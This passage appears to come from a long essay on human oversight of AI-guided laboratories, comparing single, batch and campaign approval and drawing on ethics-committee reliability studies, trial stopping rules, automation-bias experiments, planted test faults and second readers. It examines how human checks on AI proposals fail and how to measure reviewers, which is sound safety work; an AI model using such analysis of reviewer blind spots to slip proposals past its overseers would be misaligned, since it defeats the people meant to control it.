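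Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public should be able to examine that case before the agency adopts the algorithm. A laboratory taking this approach would first test whether reviewers catch faults, and only then rely on them.

One reply is that outsiders can still enforce a duty that people perform badly. The Cigna plaintiffs have a case because their plans and California law required a doctor's decision. If the rules had allowed fully automatic denials, Cigna would not have owed them even 1.2 seconds of a doctor's time. Removing the requirement would also have left PxDx, Cigna's claims-review system, in place.

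This reply is weaker for laboratories. A patient who receives a denial letter knows something has gone wrong and can appeal or sue, but no one is notified when a badly designed experiment is approved. A colleague who sees the approval in the log may reasonably assume that someone read the proposal. Green's worry therefore seems more serious in a laboratory, unless the log also records what the reviewer saw and checked.

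### What a batch has to show the reviewer

A reviewer can settle many proposals with one decision if they are alike in every respect that matters, or if the reviewer can see where they differ. Cigna's doctors could see at most that the claims in a batch shared a mismatch between diagnosis and procedure. They had no easy way to find the patients whose mismatch had a good explanation.

A laboratory can do better because its software has every quantity in every recipe. For each plate, it could show the minimum and maximum amount of each ingredient and the minimum and maximum total volume. At Ginkgo, the overfilled plate would have shown a maximum volume above the specification, and the plate with the unit-conversion error would have shown a maximum of zero for every ingredient except glucose and ribose.

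Ranges can hide dangerous combinations, because two reagents may each stay within their usual limits and still react badly in the one recipe that contains a lot of both. So the software should also show in full the few recipes that differ most from those already run. This works only if the software compares the right features. If Cigna's software had looked for unusual claims using only diagnosis and procedure codes, van Terheyden's claim would have looked ordinary.

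The reviewer also needs the list of shared assumptions, because a wrong one affects every recipe equally and may produce normal ranges and no outliers. If a stock solution is twice its labeled concentration, the planned volumes will look right on every plate, so someone has to check the label against a measurement.

Finally, reviewers need to be able to remove a single proposal. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a probability *p* that one recipe is faulty. Running a faulty recipe costs *L*, and holding back a sound one costs *s*. Removing that recipe is worthwhile if

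*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *s*.

If the reviewer can only refuse the whole plate of *m* recipes, and the others are sound, refusal is worthwhile if

*p* × *L* > (*m* − *p*) × *s*.

If *L* is 20 times *s*, the reviewer should remove a single recipe once the probability that it is faulty exceeds about 5%. If the only choice is to approve or refuse all 78 recipes on the plate, refusing them is not worthwhile even when the reviewer is certain that one is faulty, so a careful reviewer may approve a recipe they know is bad.

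Time per item is a poor measure of scrutiny when reviewers have the right display. A reviewer who spends one minute on a plate gives each recipe even less time than Cigna's doctors reportedly gave each claim, but could still notice an impossible volume or a column of zeros. A minute would not be enough to judge 78 patients, because a table of ranges cannot show how they differ.

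## Committees that approve whole research programmes

Research institutions have committees that protect people, animals and the public, and one decision by such a committee can cover thousands of later acts. Cigna's decision about its list also covered thousands of later claims, but its purpose was to save money. The committees have worked this way for decades, so their record is some guide to how well campaign review would work.

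### What a committee sees and fixes in advance

Before a study on people starts, an ethics committee reads the plan, the consent form and the information for participants. In the United States these committees are called institutional review boards. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009), testimony for the US Government Accountability Office, lists what a board must establish: that the study keeps risks to a minimum, that the risks are reasonable given the expected benefits, that participants give informed consent, and that their data stay private. After approval, staff can take hundreds of blood samples without asking the board about any of them.

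Animal-research committees approve the species, the number of animals and the procedures. A plan should also state humane endpoints, the signs of pain or illness at which researchers must relieve or end an animal's suffering. Biosafety committees cover work with dangerous microbes and genetically modified organisms, and decide how strictly a laboratory must contain them. Data monitoring committees follow the results of ongoing clinical trials.

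| Committee | What it sees | What the approved plan fixes | What leads to a new decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-research ethics | Study plan, consent form, participant information | Who may take part, what happens to them, what they learn beforehand | A change of plan, an unexpected harm, a scheduled review |
| Animal research | Procedures, expected harm and benefit | Species, numbers, procedures, humane endpoints | More animals, a new procedure, the end of the approval period |
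| Biosafety | Organisms, genetic changes, facilities | Containment and working practices | A new organism, a riskier procedure, an accident |
| Data monitoring | Results of a running trial | Timing of interim looks, stopping rules | A result beyond a stopping limit, a worrying pattern of harm |

Approvals also expire. According to Kutz, American boards review every continuing study at least once a year. A later revision of the rules exempts many low-risk studies from this requirement. Swedish animal approvals can last five years.

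Most of these approvals are for repeated procedures. In a clinical trial, the four-hundredth patient usually gets the same treatment as the first, so a committee that understands the plan knows roughly what will happen. An AI-guided laboratory may run experiments that nobody had thought of when the campaign began. Campaign review is therefore harder than what these committees do, and its results will probably be worse than theirs.

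### How often committees agree

In *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, published in *Science*, Plous and Herzog (2001) tested how reliably committees judge study plans by checking whether two committees reached the same decision about the same plan. They used a random sample of 50 American animal-research committees. Each committee submitted three protocols, or written study plans, that it had recently reviewed, and another committee in the sample reviewed them again, giving two decisions on each of 150 protocols.

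The paired decisions were statistically unrelated. When one committee disapproved a protocol, the other usually approved it. The committees had grounds to object to many of the protocols, since 61% were rated poor for clarity, research design or the justification for the type and number of animals.

Two committees can agree on most protocols even if their decisions are unrelated. If each approved 80% of protocols at random, they would both approve 64% and both reject 4%, so they would agree on 68%. But when one committee rejected a protocol, the other would still approve it 80% of the time.

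This doesn't prove that the committees were rubber-stamping. Two careful committees may look for different faults, and the original committee may have known the researchers and their facilities, while the second had only the paperwork. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a longer discussion will produce a dependable decision.

Newer evidence from England shows that committees often raise different concerns about the same study. Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, analysed minutes from exercises in which several ethics committees reviewed the same study. Fifteen committees considered a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary infections. Nine asked for changes before they would approve it, and six rejected it. They raised 130 different concerns, but only eight came up in at least half of the committees. Twenty other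 committees considered a study of sleep boxes for newborn babies. Fifteen asked for changes, and five rejected it. They raised 87 concerns, of which 14 came up in at least half of the committees.

These figures roughly show how much a single committee overlooks. The 15 committees made 315 comments, or 21 each, so the average committee raised at most 16% of the 130 concerns. For the sleep boxes, the figure is 30%. Many of the rarer concerns were administrative, such as the wording of an information sheet, so a committee that missed them did not necessarily miss a danger.

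The committees in those exercises could not question the researchers. In *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, the researchers could answer questions from the 12 committees that reviewed a trial in premature babies. None of the committees knew that others had received the same application. Nine eventually approved the trial. The three that rejected it all objected to a plan to enrol babies by default unless their parents opted out.

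Reasonable people can disagree about opt-out consent, but they are much less likely to disagree about whether two chemicals give off a toxic gas, so chemists reviewing a campaign might agree more often than ethics committees do. The chemists could still all be wrong, so measuring their agreement doesn't show how often they detect hazards.

Kutz describes a more direct test. GAO sent an invented protocol for a risky medical device to three independent review boards. One board voted unanimously to reject it, and a member called it the riskiest thing they had seen there. Another sent back so many questions that the investigators gave up. The third voted unanimously to approve it and recorded in its minutes that the protocol was "probably very safe". Two of the three boards did not approve the protocol, a far better rate than the 13.6% of Anthropic's testers who stopped a dangerous command, but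 with only three boards the confidence interval runs from 9% to 99%. GAO had also picked boards that required little paperwork, and these may have been less strict than most.

The board that approved the protocol had accepted a false claim about the device, though it could have checked the claim in a public database. Its representative told BioWorld that the protocol had looked unremarkable and that boards did not have to check applicants' credentials. A campaign reviewer can make the same mistake by judging a well-written plan without checking its facts. In Toronto, for example, nobody independently measured the concentration of the bleach solution used in the test plate.

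### When deliberate review becomes routine

English ethics committees have up to 18 members and consider about six studies in a four-hour monthly meeting, according to Trace and Kolstoe. Each study gets about 40 minutes, or up to 12 hours of members' combined time.

Other committees have heavier loads. *Improvement plans on the operation of the Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee* reports that the animal committee at Seoul National University reviewed about 1,000 protocols a year, with 15 members and nine additional reviewers. The university's biosafety committee reviewed about 200 with 12 members. If three people read each protocol, an animal reviewer would read about 125 a year and a biosafety reviewer about 50. In the United States, most institutions let a single member approve an animal protocol, according to *Institutional animal care and use committees*. Interviews with 28 committee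 members at four Canadian universities, described in *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process*, suggested that heavy workloads and the type of review can affect the outcome of a review.

Even 125 protocols a year is only two or three a week, far too few to cause the kind of decline Anthropic saw after 50 permission requests, but review can still become a formality at this pace. In *Approved Ambiguities*, Jörgensen, Weber and colleagues (2025) examined a random sample of 44 applications that Swedish animal committees decided in 2020. Each committee has 14 members, including lawyers, scientists and laypeople. The committees approved all 44 projects for five years, the longest period available, and the largest project involved 13,600 animals.

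The gaps in the applications are stronger evidence than the approval rate, which proves little by itself. Nearly a third of the applications did not mention harm to the animals in the main technical part. One public summary stated that there would be no negative effects, although the committee had classed the project as severe. Almost all of the applications stated when the researchers would have the results they needed. Only five gave clear humane endpoints (stopping rules) for every procedure, and the committees also approved the 39 that did not.

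The application form was partly responsible, since it did not cover everything that the regulations require. The Swedish authorities replaced it in 2023. Committee members may also have known enough about standard procedures to fill in some of the missing information themselves.

Asking reviewers how carefully they work would probably not have revealed these problems. *How animal ethics committees make decisions* (Milford, De Clercq and colleagues, 2025), a review of 12 studies, found that committee members said they searched thoroughly for alternatives to using animals, but transcripts and application documents showed that committees considered alternatives only sporadically. Only one of the 12 studies looked at whether committees assess the quality of the research design, and it found that American committees rarely do. A laboratory that wants design quality assessed would have to make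 it an explicit part of campaign review.

#### After the approval

Researchers may also depart from a plan once they have approval for it. Kutz describes a trial of an antipsychotic drug in Texas in which the lead researcher repeatedly handed control to a man with no licence to practise medicine in the United States. A man in the trial died in 2002 after 22 days of symptoms that included fever, a rapid heartbeat and kidney failure. The drug's warning label listed some of these side effects, but the review board had not made sure that participants knew about them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later found that the board had not supervised the trial adequately.

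It is hard to know how common such failures are, because the detection rate of programme-level review in medicine is still unknown after half a century. According to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), two federal agencies oversee about 2,300 American boards. One aims to make three or four routine inspections a year, and the other averaged 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021. At that pace, they would need about 17 years to inspect every board once. The inspections check whether boards follow the regulations, and neither agency had assessed how well boards protect people. The agencies have since consulted experts on how to measure this, but have not adopted a new method.

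### Interim looks and written stopping rules

Some clinical trials have a data monitoring committee in addition to advance approval. Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes it as a team of experts who regularly review a trial's data and recommend that the sponsor continue, modify or stop the trial. Hogan Lovells' *How to use a data monitoring committee in clinical trials* explains that the committee is often the only group that can compare the treatments during the trial, because everyone else usually does not know which patients received which treatment.

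This lets the committee find harms that no single doctor could. A doctor who sees one heart attack among ten patients will reasonably attribute it to chance, but the committee may see 40 heart attacks among patients on the new drug and 15 among the rest. In a laboratory, a fault shared by many experiments can go unnoticed in the same way when each odd result has an innocent explanation.

American rules require a monitoring committee only for certain emergency research on patients who cannot consent. Under the FDA's 2024 draft guidance, ethics boards would ask whether a trial has one if the trial could involve serious illness or vulnerable participants, according to Clinical Leader (2024). The ethics board would then know who will monitor the results when it approves the plan.

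#### One stopping rule in numbers

A committee that looks at the data often enough will eventually see a difference that is due to chance. Suppose two treatments are equally good, and the committee compares them five times with the usual statistical test, which has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is then about 14%.

A common remedy is the Haybittle–Peto rule. Before the final analysis, the committee recommends stopping for benefit only if chance alone would produce so large a difference less than once in 1,000 trials. For two groups of *n* patients each, with death rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and an average rate *p*, the committee calculates

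*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

and recommends stopping if *z* is greater than 3.29.

Suppose a trial will enrol 2,000 patients, and the committee looks at the results when each group has 500. If 60 patients have died on the old treatment and 30 on the new one, *z* is 3.31, and the committee recommends stopping so that everyone can have the new treatment. If 31 have died on the new one, *z* is 3.19 and the trial goes on. Without a written limit, people who hoped for success might well have stopped the trial in both cases. The committee can still use its judgement, since it may know of side effects that the formula leaves out. Trials also often set a lower limit for stopping because of harm.

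Trial monitoring is the best model for campaign review because it doesn't rely on anyone foreseeing everything at the start. This argument rests more on how monitoring works than on measured results. When a committee stops a trial early, nobody finds out what would have happened if it had continued, so the harm it prevented is hard to count.

### Reviewing a campaign of 2,000 reactions

Suppose software will choose 2,000 small reactions to find the best way to oxidise a compound. This would be a much larger version of the Toronto campaign, which compared six oxidants on one plate. A campaign reviewer would examine the following.

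- The aim, and whether the measurements can achieve it. In Toronto, the bleach-based oxidants used up nearly all the starting material but made little of the wanted product. A campaign that measured only how much starting material had disappeared would have chosen badly.
- The permitted materials and ranges, such as the highest temperature, concentration and volume, and the measured strength of each stock solution.
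- Combined hazards, meaning what can happen when permitted substances or conditions occur together, including in storage and waste.
- The budget of experiments, materials and instrument time.
- The stopping rules, with the name of the person who decides whether work resumes.
- A sample audit, in which a second chemist rereads perhaps 100 of the 2,000 experiments, mainly to reveal shared faults.

The approval should also list the changes that require a new approval, such as a new reagent, a wider range, extra experiments, a different measure of success or a new version of the software that picks the reactions. Without such a list, the researcher who wants a change also decides whether it matters, as happened with the injection budget in Toronto.

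#### A fault that single approvals miss

Suppose 900 of the reactions use bleach and 600 use acid, but none uses both. Each leaves 2 mL of waste, and the robot empties all of it into one bottle. Mixing bleach and acid releases chlorine, a toxic gas.

Someone who approves proposals one at a time sees 2 mL of dilute bleach in one and 2 mL of dilute acid in another, and every reaction is safe in its own vial. They can spot the danger only if they remember the earlier proposals and know that all the waste goes into one bottle. A reviewer of the whole campaign who asks where the waste goes will see that 1.8 litres of bleach waste will mix with 1.2 litres of acid waste, and can ask for a second bottle before the first reaction runs.

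#### A fault that campaign review misses

Suppose the reviewer sets maximums of 80 °C, a fourfold excess of oxidant and a fairly high concentration, after checking that each is safe when the other two settings are moderate. After 1,400 reactions, the software has learned that the yield rises with all three, so it sets all three to the maximum for the next reaction. The mixture produces heat faster than the vial can lose it, and the vial bursts.

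Reaction 1,401 was within every approved limit. The reviewer could not have read it in advance because the software chose it using results that did not exist when the programme was approved. A chemist reviewing each reaction individually could have seen the three maximums together and stopped it, but there is good reason to doubt that the chemist would still have been reading the proposals after 1,400 approvals.

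Checking every extreme combination in advance becomes impractical as the number of settings grows. Three settings have eight combinations of minimum and maximum, but ten have 1,024, and the dangerous combination may lie between the extremes. The laboratory could instead limit the heat that any reaction may release and have software calculate that heat for each proposal. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a chemical-safety agent to assess hazards before a person approves a campaign. That agent would also have missed reaction 1,401 unless it checked each new experiment as the software proposed it.

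### Adding interim looks to the campaign

The laboratory could also schedule interim reviews after 100, 500, 1,000 and 1,500 reactions. An early review is worthwhile because mistakes in the set-up affect everything that follows. The reviewer should have no stake in the campaign's success, and should see the results so far, the audit sample and how the software's proposals are changing. By reaction 1,000, a reviewer might have seen that the software was proposing increasingly hot and concentrated mixtures, and the chemist could have tightened the limits.

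Software can apply a stopping rule between these looks. Suppose 1% of reactions normally fail, for instance because a pipette is clogged. The software counts failures in each block of 50 reactions and pauses the campaign if there are too many. If failures are independent, the choice of limit has the following consequences.

| Failures in a block of 50 that cause a pause | Chance of a pause in one block if 10% of reactions now fail | Chance of at least one needless pause in 2,000 reactions |
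|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 97% | 98% |
| 3 or more | 89% | 43% |
| 4 or more | 75% | 6% |

The software makes 40 checks in 2,000 reactions, and each check adds to the chance of a false alarm, as repeated analyses of a trial's data do. A limit of two would almost certainly interrupt a healthy campaign, and staff might learn to restart it without investigating, as clinicians learned to dismiss repeated alerts. A limit of four rarely causes a needless pause and has a 94% chance of stopping a failing campaign within two blocks. No such limit would have prevented the burst vial, because that accident was the first failure.

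The Toronto work included part of such a system. In the simulated reruns, the agent had instructions to repeat a measurement once if a reference signal was too weak, and to exclude the sample if the repeat also failed. But Liu and colleagues did not test a campaign in which a predefined problem pauses the work until a person decides what to do, and nobody used the emergency stop during the real campaign.

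### No direct comparison so far

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of single approvals, batch approvals and campaign review in an AI-guided laboratory. Liu and colleagues ran a single campaign under one approval, with no other form of review for comparison. The experiment by He and colleagues on plans and steps comes closest, but it involved everyday errands and crowd workers.

A fair test would give every reviewer the same total time and plant the same faults, including isolated ones, shared ones and dangerous combinations that the software reaches only later. It must also let the software continue after each decision, because rejecting one experiment changes which experiments come next. Replaying stored data, as in Toronto, would make this possible without running new reactions, provided the data covered every experiment the software might choose. If one form of review caught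 a serious fault in 70% of campaigns and another in 50%, researchers would need about 90 campaigns per form of review for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

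## Trials of ways to keep reviewers attentive

Researchers have tried several ways to get people to check a machine's proposals more carefully. In most of the trials, doctors reviewed a few dozen cases at most, so the results are better evidence about what helps someone judge a single case than about what keeps a reviewer alert through 2,000 proposals.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

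People may be less swayed by a machine's wrong suggestion if they have to commit to their own answer before seeing it. Requiring this is one of several techniques, known as cognitive forcing, that make people think a problem through. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found in *To Trust or to Think* that such techniques can reduce overreliance on AI. Mitchell and colleagues point out that users may dislike systems designed this way.

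Later results have been mixed. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. They told participants the system had scored 96% in testing, then lowered its accuracy from 90% on the first ten sounds to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the third ten and zero on the last ten. For the last ten, the picture on the screen also came from a different recording than the sound, as an extra clue that something was wrong. Half the participants, chosen at random, saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

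Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, people who judged before seeing its answer scored 52%, and those who saw its answer first scored 65%. People who had already formed their own view still ended up with the AI's wrong answer in 48% of cases.

Based on the spread of scores, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups in the last block runs from 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. So the trial doesn't establish that judging first does harm, but it makes a large benefit in that block unlikely.

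The people who judged before seeing the AI's answers were about as accurate in those initial judgments at the end as at the start. Their confidence still fell, and sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who kept disagreeing with a supposedly excellent system doubted themselves instead of the system. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly. Real software would probably deteriorate less dramatically, which might make the decline even harder to notice. A laboratory should therefore track its software's failure rate and not count on reviewers to notice a decline.

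Two other trials varied the order in which people saw advice. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 doctors up to six written cases to diagnose in an hour. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average, and those who wrote their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and the next steps for the patient, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The AI alone scored higher on average than either group, so being drawn towards its answers usually helped.

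In the experiments reported in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians each assessed 12 images of skin conditions with an AI that was wrong on two or three of them. Both groups did worse on the images the AI got wrong if they had seen its answer first. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study by the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI, physicians deferred especially strongly when a language model's written explanation came first.

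These two results are consistent if judging first helps people resist bad advice but also makes them reject some good advice. Suppose it raises the share of faulty plates that a reviewer stops by 10 percentage points, and the share of good ones by 2. If two of 480 plates were faulty, as at Ginkgo, the reviewer would make more mistakes overall. Judging first would then be worthwhile only if passing a faulty plate were at least about 50 times worse than stopping a good one. That is plausible if the fault could cause a dangerous reaction, but not if it would only waste a few reagents. This doesn't explain the heart-sound results, where judging first failed even when the advice was usually wrong.

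Judging first may also take longer. The doctors in Everett and colleagues' study spent 688 seconds on a case when they judged first and 631 when the AI went first, though this difference could also be due to chance. Excluding the six doctors who did not follow the instructions raises the judge-first time to 723 seconds. An extra 57 seconds per decision would add almost eight hours to a review of 480 plates and 570 hours to a review of 36,000 recipes. Judging first is better suited to campaign review, where an extra hour matters little.

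### Telling reviewers where to look

Reviewers may need less effort if something tells them which proposals are doubtful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of this idea with 72 physicians trained in using AI. Each assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically serious errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. The rating was the average from three language models of different families.

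Physicians with the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half of the 14 points by which flawed advice lowered physicians' scores in the 2025 trial, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. Physicians saw the benchmark figure and the traffic lights together, so the trial can't show which of them helped. The lights seem more likely to have helped, because a general accuracy figure doesn't show which three cases are wrong. An explicit sign of doubt may also matter, since Yan's participants approved almost half of the faulty actions that were referred to them without a reason.

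A traffic-light rating takes only a moment to read, so reviewers would spend most of the extra time on proposals marked red. That time depends on how many red lights are false alarms. Suppose the ratings turn red for 80% of faulty proposals and 5% of sound ones. With three faulty cases in six, as in the trial, 94% of red lights are correct. With two faulty plates in 480, the reviewer would see about 25 red lights, and only one or two would mark a real fault. Checking 25 plates for ten minutes each would take about four hours, which is manageable, but reviewers might start to dismiss the lights, as doctors dismiss drug alerts.

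Ratings are most useful for single approvals and batches, where the reviewer has many proposals to sort. A campaign reviewer should read the whole plan anyway, though ratings could still mark the assumptions that most need checking.

### When the second opinion shares the first one's errors

A rating can also be wrong on exactly the proposals where the reviewer needs it. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, argue that a second opinion reduces errors only to the extent that it fails on different cases from the first. They give an invented example of 1,000 diagnoses:

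| Who was wrong | Cases |
|---|---|
| The clinician only | 80 |
| The model only | 60 |
| Both | 15 |
| Neither | 845 |

The clinician is wrong in 95 cases and the model in 75. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about seven cases, but both are wrong in 15. The model is wrong in 7.5% of all cases but in 16% of those the clinician gets wrong. Someone who knew only that the model was 92.5% accurate would expect about half as many shared errors as there are.

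Errors often coincide because some cases are hard for everyone. Amoei and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment with 27 versions of a program, written independently by different people. In a million tests of each version, the programs failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Using three models as raters may therefore help less than it seems to. If each model misses 20% of faults independently, all three miss the same fault less than 1% of the time, but if they all miss the same faults, they still miss 20%. A chemist may be a better partner for a model than another model is, because in a comparison on 2,133 medical cases that Amoei and colleagues also cite, models' errors differed more from people's errors than from other models' errors.

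Shared errors could even make a traffic light harmful. A hypothetical reviewer might stop 30% of faulty proposals without ratings, but 60% of those marked red and 15% of those marked green, because a green light is reassuring. If the light turns red for 80% of faults, the reviewer stops 51% of them. If it turns red for only a quarter, the reviewer stops 26%, fewer than without ratings. In this example, the ratings help only if the light turns red for more than a third of faults.

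Measuring whether errors overlap takes a great many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject a model if joint errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance. At the error rates in their example, a pair whose errors were independent would pass that test in only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits of 20,000. Real faults in a laboratory may be far rarer than these errors, so the laboratory would need to create some deliberately.

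### Planted faults

Airports already use threat image projection, in which software inserts pictures of weapons or bombs into X-ray images of real bags and afterwards tells the screener that the threat was artificial. The pictures appear often enough that screeners expect to see threats, and the airport gets a record of how many of the pictures each screener finds.

Inserting artificial threats is more clearly useful for measuring screeners' performance than for improving it. Airports can count how many artificial threats their screeners detect, but real bombs are too rare to measure whether screeners get better at detecting them. The evidence for improvement therefore comes mainly from experiments such as Wolfe's, in which bursts of frequent targets raised both detections and false alarms.

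Signal detection theory predicts the same trade-off. If a reviewer with *d′* = 2 sees 1,000 proposals, ten of them faulty, and treats a miss and a false rejection as equally bad, the reviewer catches one of the ten at the best threshold. If the laboratory adds 100 proposals with planted faults, about 10% of all proposals are faulty. At the new best threshold, the reviewer catches between four and five of the ten real faults but also rejects 18 sound proposals, up from one at most. Reading time rises by 10%. The gain would disappear if reviewers could recognise the planted faults, or cared less about them than about real ones.

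Mitchell and colleagues propose testing the people who oversee AI agents by planting known errors, which they call canaries, in the agents' output. They suggest that a reviewer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining. They have not tested the proposal. They warn that it is a form of workplace surveillance, and that measures like this tend to lose their value once people aim for a good score.

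#### How many planted faults a laboratory needs

A laboratory might want to know whether a reviewer catches about 15% of faults, roughly the rate of Anthropic's testers, or about 50%. It can plant *n* faults and set a pass mark. If detections are independent, a reviewer with detection rate *d* catches exactly *k* of them with probability

C(*n*, *k*) × *d*^*k* × (1 − *d*)^(*n* − *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* faults from *n*. Adding these probabilities up gives the risk of each kind of wrong verdict.

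| Faults planted | Pass mark | Chance that a 15% reviewer passes | Chance that a 50% reviewer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 16% | 19% |
| 10 | 4 | 5% | 17% |
| 20 | 7 | 2% | 6% |
| 30 | 10 | 1% | 2% |

Ten planted faults are enough for a usable answer, and 20 make it fairly reliable. Adding 20 faulty plates to Ginkgo's 480 would take less time than most other remedies. At a minute per plate, the reviewer would spend 20 more minutes, and someone would also need time to design the faulty plates.

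If one form of review catches 15% of faults and another catches 50%, a laboratory would need to plant about 27 faults for each form to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a difference between 15% and 25% would take about 250 planted faults for each form, so a single laboratory could recognise a big improvement but probably not a modest one.

A single missed canary is weak evidence of inattention, because a reviewer who catches half of all faults misses any given one half the time. Sending people on a break after every miss would mostly interrupt competent reviewers. Three misses in a row are better evidence, since a reviewer who catches only 15% of faults has a 61% chance of missing three in a row, compared with 12.5% for one who catches half.

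Planted faults need to vary. Twenty plates with the same unit error would test whether the reviewer knows about that error, and the detections would hardly be independent. The laboratory also needs a reliable safeguard between the approval queue and the robots, so that experiments with planted faults never run.

Planting faults works best when people approve experiments one at a time or in batches. Someone who reviews one campaign a month, with one planted fault in each, would see only ten faults in ten months. A laboratory could get results sooner by adding several faults to an old plan and giving it to several reviewers, but they would know it was an exercise and might read more carefully than usual.

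### Holding reviewers to account

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick also reported in 2000 that people made fewer automation errors when experimenters held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The experiment used a short laboratory task, so it is unknown whether the effect would last for months.

What a reviewer is accountable for probably matters a great deal. Cigna's doctors were accountable too, but their monthly scorecards counted how many cases they had cleared. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing output targets and not giving oversight to anyone who benefits when the AI's work goes ahead. The second recommendation would rule out researchers approving experiments for their own projects.

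It is hard to hold reviewers accountable for accuracy when nobody knows which proposals were faulty. A laboratory could score reviewers on planted faults, or ask them to explain a few randomly chosen approvals to a colleague. Ten five-minute explanations a week would take each person less than an hour. In a campaign review, the reviewer can write the reasons into the approval itself, which is much easier for one approval than for 2,000.

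### Rotating reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest enforcing breaks, moving people between tasks, and splitting long periods of oversight into shifts. Airport screeners who chose their own breaks did as well as those limited to 20-minute sessions, so forcing a change every 20 minutes seems unnecessary for people who control their own pace.

Rotating reviewers can at best keep them as good as they are when fresh, and Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

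Rotation also means that each new reviewer has to learn what the campaign is for and what has already run, and that nobody sees the whole series. Someone reviewing acid reactions on Thursday might remember the bleach reactions approved on Monday, but only if they had reviewed those too. Rotation therefore suits long queues of unrelated proposals. For a campaign, it is probably better to keep the same reviewer, shorten their sessions, and bring in a newcomer for one of the interim reviews.

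### Adding a second reader

If two reviewers each catch half of all faults and their misses are independent, together they catch 75%. Having a second reviewer read everything doubles the reviewing time.

A second reader adds less if they rely on the first. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI was the second reader, and the researchers instructed it to analyse each case independently before combining its conclusions with the doctor's. In a random sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had already received them, and 3% of the time when it had not. The analysis was small and not planned in advance, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

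People also defer to other reviewers. Gaube and colleagues found that physicians followed wrong advice that supposedly came from a radiologist. If two readers each catch half the faults, together they catch 75% when they work independently, but only 62.5% if the second copies the first's approval half the time. The benefit can vanish if both readers relax because they know somebody else is checking. If each then catches only 30%, the pair catches 51% even without copying, about the same as one careful reader alone.

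Second readers should therefore decide before they see the first reader's decision, and preferably have different expertise. A chemist and the engineer who maintains the robots are less likely to overlook the same fault than two chemists from one group. When a clinician and a model disagree, Amoei and colleagues would send the case to an independent second clinician, because routinely deferring to either side would remove the independence that makes the comparison useful. A laboratory could similarly send disagreements between two reviewers to an independent third.

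When people approve experiments one at a time, a second reader is practical only for a small share of proposals, such as those involving toxic reagents or high temperatures. A second reader is much more practical for campaign review, where a few hours of work can cover thousands of experiments. The second review may also catch a good deal that the first missed, since the English ethics committees raised largely different concerns about the same study. If two campaign reviewers each listed the hazards and compared lists only after both had finished, they would probably find problems that neither would have found alone.
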